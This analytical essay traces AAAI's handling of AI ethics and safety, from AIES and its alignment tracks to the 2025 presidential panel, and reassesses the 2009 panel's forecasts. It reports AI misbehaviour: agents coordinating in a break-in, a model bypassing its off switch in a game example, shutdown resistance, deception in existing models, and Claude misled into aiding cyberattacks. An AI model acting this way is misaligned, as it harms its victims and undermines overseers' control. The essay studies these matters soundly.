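Displacement is a testable claim about cause and effect. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. People who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. This counts against the simplest version of Crawford's claim, but it does not show how a minister or a foundation with a fixed budget would respond.

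AIES's record does not fit the claim very well either. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* classed half of the AIES papers from 2018 to 2021 as agnostic on whether AI harms some groups more than others, though the share fell from 70% in 2018 to 34% in 2021. AIES had so few talks about superintelligence that it is hard to see how distant risk could have caused this agnosticism. Abstraction seems to have been the bigger obstacle, since fewer than half of the papers counted as concrete.

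### Do ethics venues neglect catastrophe?

Bostrom, Max Tegmark and others think the risks from very advanced AI matter far more than present problems. If they are right, a conference on AI and society that rarely discusses those risks is neglecting its most important subject. It also wastes expertise, because whether a small chance of catastrophe justifies large sacrifices now is a question for ethicists, economists and lawyers, the people AIES was set up to attract.

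One reply is that AIES can only publish papers that people submit. Researchers who work on loss of control mostly post their papers online without waiting for a conference, and those who want peer review can submit elsewhere. A conference also does not have to cover every topic.

Andrew Ng, another member of the 2009 panel, gave a more fundamental reply. He said he did not worry about advanced AI for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars, since nobody had set foot there and so nobody could work on the problem productively. His point is that research on even a large problem has little value if it would hardly help solve it.

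This position was defensible in 2015, though Soares and colleagues had already shown that people could do precise work on the shutdown problem without a dangerous machine to examine. It is difficult to defend now. In its call for papers for February 2027, AAAI (2026) asked how to measure safety when systems recognise that they are being tested and how to oversee systems that do AI research, and researchers can study both questions on existing models.

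The asthma comparison is weaker than it looks, because medicine has cancer journals, whereas Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to AI safety. Until one exists, ethicists and lawyers who might contribute work on catastrophic risk have few obvious places to present it.

### How often the two fields cite each other

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured how much the two fields engage with each other. They had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, give each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how seriously it engages with the other field's positions and one for how far it combines the two fields' concerns. They counted a score of 3 or 4 as high and sorted the papers into four groups: critical bridging (high on both), radical confrontation (high on engagement only), compartmentalised coexistence (high on combination only) and disengagement (low on both).

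| | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Never refer to the other field | 75% | 60% |
| Confrontation | 26 (1.5%) | 6 (0.3%) |
| Coexistence | 24 (1.4%) | 48 (2.7%) |
| Bridging | 21 (1.2%) | 38 (2.1%) |

The other 95.4% of the papers showed disengagement. Safety researchers mention ethics, usually in passing, more often than ethics researchers mention safety. Ethics researchers are more than four times as likely as safety researchers to reject the other side's framing of the problem.

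Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define "disengagement" as a deliberate refusal to engage, but they measured only whether papers left a topic out, so the label makes their main result sound worse than it is. Someone who proves a theorem about fair lending has no particular reason to discuss reward tampering. It is more telling that three-quarters of the ethics papers never mention safety.

The scores are somewhat uncertain. When the two researchers scored 272 of the papers themselves, their agreement with the model was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures are not an independent check. Errors of this size could move many of the 163 papers between the small categories, but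 could hardly turn the 95% into a minority.

The fields meet mostly over value alignment. About a third of the confronting and bridging papers deal with moral reasoning or with teaching machines what people want, compared with a tenth of the disengaged papers. Bridging papers apply safety techniques to ethical questions, such as whose values a model should learn. Confronting papers raise doubts about whether conflicting values can be combined into a single target at all. None of the 91 confronting and bridging papers deals with technical robustness, the subject of Dietterich's presidential address.

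Competition between developers is another shared topic. The papers that discuss it largely agree that racing undermines safety, as Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued at the first AIES, but differ on whether companies and states could maintain an agreement.

### AAAI's code of ethics

AAAI had meanwhile begun to write safety into its own rules. Its Executive Council adopted a Code of Professional Ethics and Conduct on 28 January 2019, during the society's meeting in Honolulu. AAAI adapted it from the code ACM had revised in 2018, largely by replacing "computing professionals" with "AI professionals".

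Two of its provisions concern dangerous systems. Members must report signs of risk that might result in harm, and may need to "blow the whistle" if their leaders do nothing. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers must reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use, or not deploy it.

Read literally, the second rule is strict enough to cover most of the leading models, whose makers discover new abilities and faults after release. But AAAI did not specify who decides whether risks are predictable, or what counts as frequent. The heaviest penalty is expulsion from the society, which would not stop a company from releasing a model. The code also does not mention loss of control. AAAI had asked its 2008 panel whether research guidelines would be worthwhile, and this general, mostly borrowed code is the closest it came to an answer in the following decade.

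### SafeAI and the special tracks

Safety research was also finding a place at AAAI's main conference, where work on ethics had been scarce. *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research* (2018) counted keywords in 110,108 papers and suggested that AAAI authors paid little attention to ethics compared with fashionable techniques.

The first step was SafeAI, a workshop that began in 2019 and became annual. SafeAI's page, *The AAAI's Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, lists the workshop's subjects as safety engineering, ethically aligned design, regulation and standards. These are closer to the concerns of people who certify aircraft than of people who worry about superintelligence, but the workshop included both outlooks. At the fifth meeting, in Washington in February 2023, the organisers accepted 28 of 48 submissions, 17 of them as full papers. One accepted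 paper, by Stuart Russell and three colleagues, was on machines that learn human preferences from several teachers.

That same week AAAI held its first special track on safety, a section of the main conference with its own chairs and keywords. The topics in AAAI's *Call for Papers for the Special Track on Safe and Robust AI* closely resemble those in Dietterich's 2016 address. They include planning under uncertainty, noticing when a model is wrong, coping with unfamiliar conditions and formal verification. A year later AAAI added fairness, explanation and the faults of generative AI, such as invented facts and leaked data, and added "Responsible" to the track's title.

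For 2025, AAAI replaced this with a track on AI alignment. Its chairs included Yoshua Bengio, two researchers from Anthropic, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, whose off-switch argument Carey had criticized at the first AIES. The chairs listed superintelligence as a topic and wanted alignment treated as a research question "on the same level" as making AI more capable.

The papers have moved only a little toward the topics in the calls for papers. The last column below counts papers on long-term risk using the same rule as for the first AIES, but applied only to titles. The count includes papers on machines that might resist shutdown and on methods for supervising AI that is better at a task than its supervisors.

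| Conference | Track | Papers | Long-term risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI-23 | Safe and Robust AI | 76 | 0 |
| AAAI-24 | Safe, Robust and Responsible AI | 109 | 0 |
| AAAI-25 | AI Alignment | 66 | 3 |
| AAAI-26 | AI Alignment | 106 | 3 |

The alignment track has thus had a smaller share of such papers than the first AIES had of such talks. AAAI (2026) lists one paper in the track on how well language models write Chinese essays and another on diagnosing melanoma. Also counting papers on deceptive or misaligned behaviour in existing models, and on tracking large training runs, would raise the 2026 figure to about nine. The old distinction is hardest to apply here, because deception by a machine was a long-term worry in 2015 and researchers now measure it in the laboratory.

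One of the three papers from 2025, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* by Andrew Garber, Russell and colleagues, continued the older theoretical work by dropping the assumption that the person knows everything the machine knows. An invented example shows what changes. Half of a robot's plans are routine and half are risky, and only the robot can tell which. Conditions are good half the time and bad the other half, and only the person can tell which. A routine plan is worth 5 in good conditions and 1 in bad ones, while a risky plan is worth 3 in good conditions and −5 in bad ones.

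If the robot always waits for approval, the person allows plans in good conditions and stops them in bad ones, where their average value is −2. The average result is (5 + 3 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 2. If the robot waits only with risky plans and carries out routine ones without asking, the average is (5 + 1 + 3 + 0) / 4 = 2.25. So even a robot that shares the person's goals exactly, and serves a perfectly rational person, does best by sometimes bypassing the off switch. In this example, the robot has no reason to bypass it if it can tell the person which kind of plan it has. However, Garber and colleagues found that a limited communication channel can make the robot defer less.

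The 2027 call goes furthest, replacing "Superintelligence" in its list of topics with "Recursive self-improvement and automated AI research". The chairs ask how people can oversee systems that do AI research, including safety research, and how anyone would notice if that oversight were failing. Corrigibility is among the keywords. In 2009 AAAI's panel reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, but AAAI now invites papers on the process the panel doubted. Two chairs drew up the call, and it doesn't commit AAAI to any estimate of the danger, but it suggests that they take the possibility seriously.

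### Where technical safety belongs

Between 2023 and 2026, AAAI published 357 papers in its safety and alignment tracks, and alignment is now one of its conference's three technical tracks. A computer scientist with a new method for making models safer would more naturally submit it to AAAI than to AIES. Few would now submit a paper like Carey's to AIES, though its call for papers would still allow it.

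AIES and AAAI's alignment track share researchers and topics. Aylin Caliskan, a programme chair of AIES 2026, published a paper on bias against stigmatised groups in AAAI's 2026 alignment track. Vincent Conitzer, a founding member of the AIES steering committee, and his colleagues published one there on whether to treat people's changing moral judgements as noise. In 2025, AIES published a philosophical account of how to explain the inner workings of neural networks. For 2027, the chairs of AAAI's track have asked for work on AI's cumulative effects on institutions and labour, which are among AIES's subjects.

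AAAI's main conference lacks the mixture of disciplines that AIES was founded to provide. Its track chairs since 2023 have come almost entirely from computer science and engineering, much like the 2009 panel. AAAI is also not the centre of technical safety research. Researchers often publish new safety work as preprints and blog posts, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to collect many of their safety papers from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers.

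## The 2025 presidential panel and a check of the 2009 judgements

In the summer of 2024, while AAAI was preparing its first alignment track, its president, Francesca Rossi, convened a second panel. Rossi, who had co-chaired the society's ethics committee and helped to lead the first AIES, invited 24 other researchers to study where the field was heading. AAAI (2025) published their report, *Future of AI Research*, in March 2025. Horvitz's panel had made judgements on some of the same questions in 2009, and enough has happened since to check those judgements.

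### Rossi's panel and its survey

AAAI had set up the first panel to respond to worries about the long-term future. Rossi wanted hers to survey the whole field. Her report has 17 chapters, on subjects from hardware to geopolitics, each covering its topic's history, current trends and open problems. Panel members chaired the chapters, and 15 other contributors helped with some of them. The panelists spoke online every month and met once in person, for a full day in January 2025.

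Two chapters address some of the questions raised in 2009. Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell chaired the chapter on ethics and safety. Yoshua Bengio and Peter Norvig contributed to the one on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

Rossi also surveyed AAAI's wider community, which the first panel had not done, and 475 people responded. Of these, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

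Respondents could skip topics, and many did. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, but only 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a body. AAAI did not state how many answered on ethics and safety, but nearly all the percentages in that chapter match whole numbers of people out of 160 (49.38%, for example, is 79 out of 160). The number was therefore probably 160, about a third of all respondents. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and this sample was also self-selected, a source of bias that AAAI warns about in its chapter on robots.

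### Ethics and safety in the 2025 report

The chairs of the 2009 panel had traced fears of losing control of AI to novels, films and futurists, but Conitzer and Russell traced them to Turing's 1951 warning and to an argument Russell had helped set out in 2015. According to that argument, people may specify a very capable machine's objectives badly, and the machine would then have reasons to resist being stopped.

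They presented this as the reasoning of one community of researchers, but they also called machines taking control the "obvious consequence" of making them more capable than people, which is too strong. Whether a machine has a reason to preserve itself depends on how its makers design its goals, and since 2015 researchers working on shutdown have looked for designs that remove that reason. Nobody has found a fully satisfactory one, which is a good reason to worry but does not make machines taking control a logical necessity.

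Conitzer and Russell also explained why AI researchers had avoided the subject. The field had been through several "winters", when funding and respect collapsed after researchers promised too much. Researchers learned not to speculate about the future, and philosophers such as Nick Bostrom did so instead. This explanation fits the wariness toward futurists in the 2009 interim report.

Conitzer and Russell wrote that companies could now steer a leading model partly by giving it principles in plain English, an idea most researchers would have laughed at five years earlier. They called current methods of this kind "extremely brittle". Their open questions included what early signs would show that AI systems were escaping human control, and whether formally verifying a neural network's safety was hopeless. The first panel had recommended research on verification 16 years earlier.

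Survey respondents worried mostly about existing harms. Asked for the most pressing ethical challenges, 75% chose misinformation, 59% privacy and 49% responsibility. The published summary has no figure for loss of control. About 56% thought that short-term ethics researchers and long-term risk researchers should coordinate more, and 76% favoured joint conferences as a way to do so.

### What the AGI survey found

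*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) quotes the best-known results from the AGI chapter. Of the respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 77% gave designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits priority over pursuing AGI directly. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that 84% thought neural networks alone would not be enough for AGI. Some respondents wanted to halt AGI research until people could fully control the resulting systems, but 70% opposed this.

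Fortune (2025) contrasted the 76% with the forecasts of company leaders such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had said that AGI could come as early as 2026. Both groups' circumstances could affect their views, since company leaders need investors and most academics cannot see unreleased models or afford to train their own.

The press often reported the result as broader than it was. The survey asked only about scaling as a route to AGI and set no date. A respondent could have called scaling unlikely to work and still expected AGI within ten years by some other method. "Unlikely" is also as vague as the 2009 phrase "low likelihood".

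Some of the panelists' explanations now look outdated. In IBM's *Beyond big models*, Rossi said that AI still struggled with fundamental reasoning tasks, but by the autumn of 2026 AI had proved long-standing conjectures in mathematics and computer science. TechSpot quoted Russell criticising vast investments in scaling without a comparable effort to understand the systems, and that criticism has held up better.

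In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had been the main cause of the growth in models' abilities in recent years. Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and outsiders had usually overestimated the number. The respondents may therefore have been right that scale alone would not be enough, but anyone who inferred that progress would be slow was wrong.

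*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says the central disagreement in the field is arguably whether scaling is enough to reach AGI. It also describes a stronger form of the sceptical view, in which present systems can neither reach AGI nor invent the designs that would. If present systems cannot reach AGI but can discover better designs, the intelligence explosion in Good's argument could still start from them.

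### Criticisms of the survey

O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, noted that AAAI's survey was smaller than theirs. They objected more strongly to a 2023 survey that had asked 2,778 researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. O'Donovan and colleagues thought such questions treated researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hid the researchers' uncertainty. AAAI's survey, by contrast, had asked researchers to reflect on their own field.

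In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked 4,260 researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3% named an existential risk and 4% named alignment or control, while 11% named malicious use. They concluded that most researchers regard AI as a normal technology, not a potential superintelligence.

Their question cannot show that. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening, so both surveys can be accurate. O'Donovan and colleagues also had a low response rate. They invited 99,516 people and reported a rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the questionnaire, and only about 5% of those invited finished it.

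Opinion may have shifted since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems. This does not show that AAAI's 70% changed their minds, because a person can oppose a complete halt and still want a slower pace.

### The two panels compared

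| | 2008–2009 | 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Members, with chairs | 25 | 25, plus 15 contributors |
| Meetings | Email and telephone, then a weekend at Asilomar | Monthly online calls, then one day in person |
| Wider opinion | No survey | 475 survey responses |
| Publication | Interim report of a few pages | Full report of 17 chapters, then public webinars |
| Source given for fears of losing control | Science fiction and futurists | Turing, and the difficulty of specifying objectives |
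| Message on safety | Scientists are comfortable; radical outcomes are unlikely | Technical and regulatory means are lacking |

Seven people sat on both panels: Dietterich, Etzioni, Horvitz, Mackworth, Selman, Stone and Tambe. Eight members of the second panel, including Rossi, had served as AAAI's president, so it was not a group of outsiders opposing the earlier view. The main change in membership was that Russell now chaired a chapter and Bengio, who had become one of the best-known voices on catastrophic risk, contributed to another.

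Nearly all the members were still computer scientists. In her introduction, Rossi wrote that AI researchers needed to work with psychologists, sociologists, philosophers and economists. David Waltz's group had made a similar recommendation in 2009, but neither panel included a professional economist.

The second panel was much more open than the first. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), it drew on feedback from the community, and AAAI's *The Future of AI Research* offers 14 recorded lectures about the findings. Readers can see who chaired each chapter, but not how far the 25 members agreed with one another. Neither panel published its members' probabilities for loss of control or an intelligence explosion.

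### Intelligence explosion: the loop has begun, but its strength is unknown

The scepticism of 2009 rested mainly on the field's slow progress. The chairs described their own time accurately, but progress did not stay slow over the next 17 years, so that reason for scepticism no longer holds.

Good's argument depends on machines that can do the work of AI researchers, and models can now do part of that work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed each experiment and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent carried it out. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem from a group of 24 human experts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, so the best model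 at that time was probably well below the best human.

This bears on one of the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion, that extra machine researchers would soon be waiting for computers. A researcher who learns the same amount from fewer experiments needs less computing power. The benefit depends on how much of the work this applies to. Suppose a laboratory spends half its experimental computing on problems like those in *TasteVal*. If it does that half 2.3 times as efficiently, its total computing falls to 0.5 + 0.5/2.3 = 0.72 of what it was, and it finishes its programme about 1.4 times as fast. If the other half does not improve, even perfect choices on the first half could only double the speed.

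Eight problems are also a small sample, and Jaffe and Sherburn chose them, whereas much of research is deciding which problems to work on. Kaplan's views support both sides. If algorithms have driven most recent progress, machines that discover algorithms could speed it up considerably. But he also called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and machine researchers cannot quickly produce more of it.

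The decisive question, to which Good assumed an answer, is still whether each round of improvement makes the next one easier or harder. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists among its open questions how fast AI research gets harder, how much AI would have to help to keep progress constant, and how far the time needed for physical experiments would limit growth. Nobody has measured these well enough to predict an intelligence explosion or rule one out.

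Expert opinion has moved further than the evidence. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Experts in this field have predicted dates that were too early and dates that were too late, and such forecasts deserve the same caution as the panel's reassuring view did in 2009. Events have neither confirmed nor refuted the panel's view of an intelligence explosion. If its doubt about a *coming* singularity meant that none was near, it was right for at least 17 years.

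### Loss of control: no large-scale case, and a weak reason for comfort

As of December 2026, the large-scale loss of control of AI systems that the panel doubted had not happened, but smaller failures had. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in August 2026 that many of OpenAI's agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had coordinated and taken part in a break-in at another company. The interim report's conclusion still technically holds because it covers only "large-scale" loss of control, but a member of the public who heard in 2009 that scientists were comfortable would not have expected such an incident.

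METR's later work is more informative about why things have not gone worse. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It also judged Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

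The panel's comfort in 2009 rested on the same reason, that machines were not good enough to be dangerous. That is a good reason while it remains true, but it weakens with every improvement in AI and is no guide to how people would control more capable machines. A better reason would be a demonstrated ability to predict and correct what the systems do. The panel was right to recommend research toward that ability, on understanding and verifying complex systems, but the field has not yet fulfilled the recommendation.

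The subject has also moved into politics. In September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, with the Future of Life Institute, held a forum in the US Capitol on AGI, including loss of control. According to the Federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), participants looked for warning signs and for "no-regrets" actions, which would be worth taking however the argument about AGI turns out. The 2009 panel took this approach to crime, and could have taken it to AGI without giving up any of its scepticism.

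### Criminal use: the panel's best forecast

AAAI warned in the interim report that people, organisations and "hostile governments" might use AI for malicious purposes, though it knew of no case. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a few important decisions. Claude also produced false results, such as passwords that did not work, which slowed the attackers down.

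Ordinary criminals have benefited from AI too. Conitzer and Russell described romance scams in which AI changes the scammer's face during a live video call, which goes beyond the speech synthesiser the panelists imagined at Asilomar.

The panel was less accurate about the means. Its members expected specialised malware that would learn about its victims. The attackers of 2025 instead used a commercial general-purpose assistant, after falsely presenting the work to it as a legitimate security test. Safety measures inside commercial models therefore became an important defence against crime, which nobody on the panel seems to have predicted.

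### Machines that feign emotion, and who pays for harm

The panel made no prediction about machines that seem to care, but it asked what would follow if people responded to feelings the machines did not have. This turned out to be a good question. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is over a million people. Conitzer and Russell cited a Florida mother who blamed a chatbot for her son's suicide, and asked whether systems aimed at children should undergo ethical review first.

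The chairs had assumed that a machine's feelings "do not exist in reality". Most researchers still think so, but the question is less settled than it looked in 2009. In 2025 Anthropic began a research programme on whether its models might have interests that matter morally.

Waltz's group had also asked who should pay when an autonomous system causes harm that nobody foresaw. The European Union's revised product liability law partly answers this question. It covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but does not have to prove negligence. In judging whether a product was defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning after it is sold.

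Foreseeability still matters, however, because in most cases a maker can escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Makers of neural networks may find this defence attractive because nobody fully understands these systems, and courts have yet to decide how broadly it applies. In the United States, the Florida mother's case was settled in early 2026 without a final ruling on fault. Conitzer and Russell listed the division of responsibility among the firms that supply a system's parts as an open problem, and it remains unsolved.

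### What members of the 2009 panel say now

Horvitz's public position has shifted the most since 2015, when he played down loss of control in a BBC interview. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In December 2025, AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) published a discussion of AGI between him, Russell, Rossi and Holger Hoos.

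His recent research has returned to the biology that inspired the meeting at Asilomar. In October 2025 he and his colleagues published a study in *Science* of the software that companies making DNA to order use to check for dangerous sequences. They used AI design tools to rewrite known toxins as different sequences that might still work, and the software missed many of them. Before publishing, they helped the software's suppliers fix it, after which it caught about 97% of the sequences most likely to be dangerous. They also restricted access to the sensitive data. Unlike the panel, they identified a specific hazard and offered a specific remedy, as the biologists did in 1975.

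Andrew Ng, still a sceptic, said in 2025 that AGI was overhyped and that people would long be able to do many things AI could not. He then proposed a test in which a judge would give a candidate, either an AI or a skilled professional, several days of ordinary computer work. An AI that did as well as the professional would pass. Others could use this test to check his forecast, whereas the 2009 panel gave them no comparable way to check its conclusions.

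Tom Mitchell has turned to employment, which the interim report did not cover, and co-chaired a US National Academies study of AI and the future of work, published in November 2024. Dietterich, Selman, Etzioni, Mackworth, Stone and Tambe contributed to Rossi's report, which includes a warning that the means to deal with AI's risks are lacking. Their contributions are weaker evidence of their personal views than a signed statement would be, since each worked mainly on particular chapters.

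### What the panel could have known in 2009

Hardly anyone in 2009 foresaw how far neural networks would go, so it would be unfair to blame the panel for missing it. But in June 2009, a month before the panel's briefing in Pasadena, panel member Ng, with Rajat Raina and Anand Madhavan, presented a method for training large neural networks on graphics processors, the kind of chip that made this progress possible and that the AI industry now depends on. For a network with 100 million adjustable values, the method cut training time from several weeks to about a day. This result was a reason to doubt that the recent pace of progress would continue unchanged, though nobody could have predicted today's language models from it.

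The 2008–2009 panel could also have considered the argument that a machine would have reasons to protect itself, which Steve Omohundro had made at a small AGI conference in March 2008. The panel's interim report contains no reply to him. Conitzer and Russell repeated the argument in AAAI's 2025 report.

The panel could have made its scepticism more useful without having to predict anything correctly. Its members could have named the developments that would change their minds, such as a machine that chose AI experiments better than an expert, and asked AAAI to look at the question again when one of them happened.
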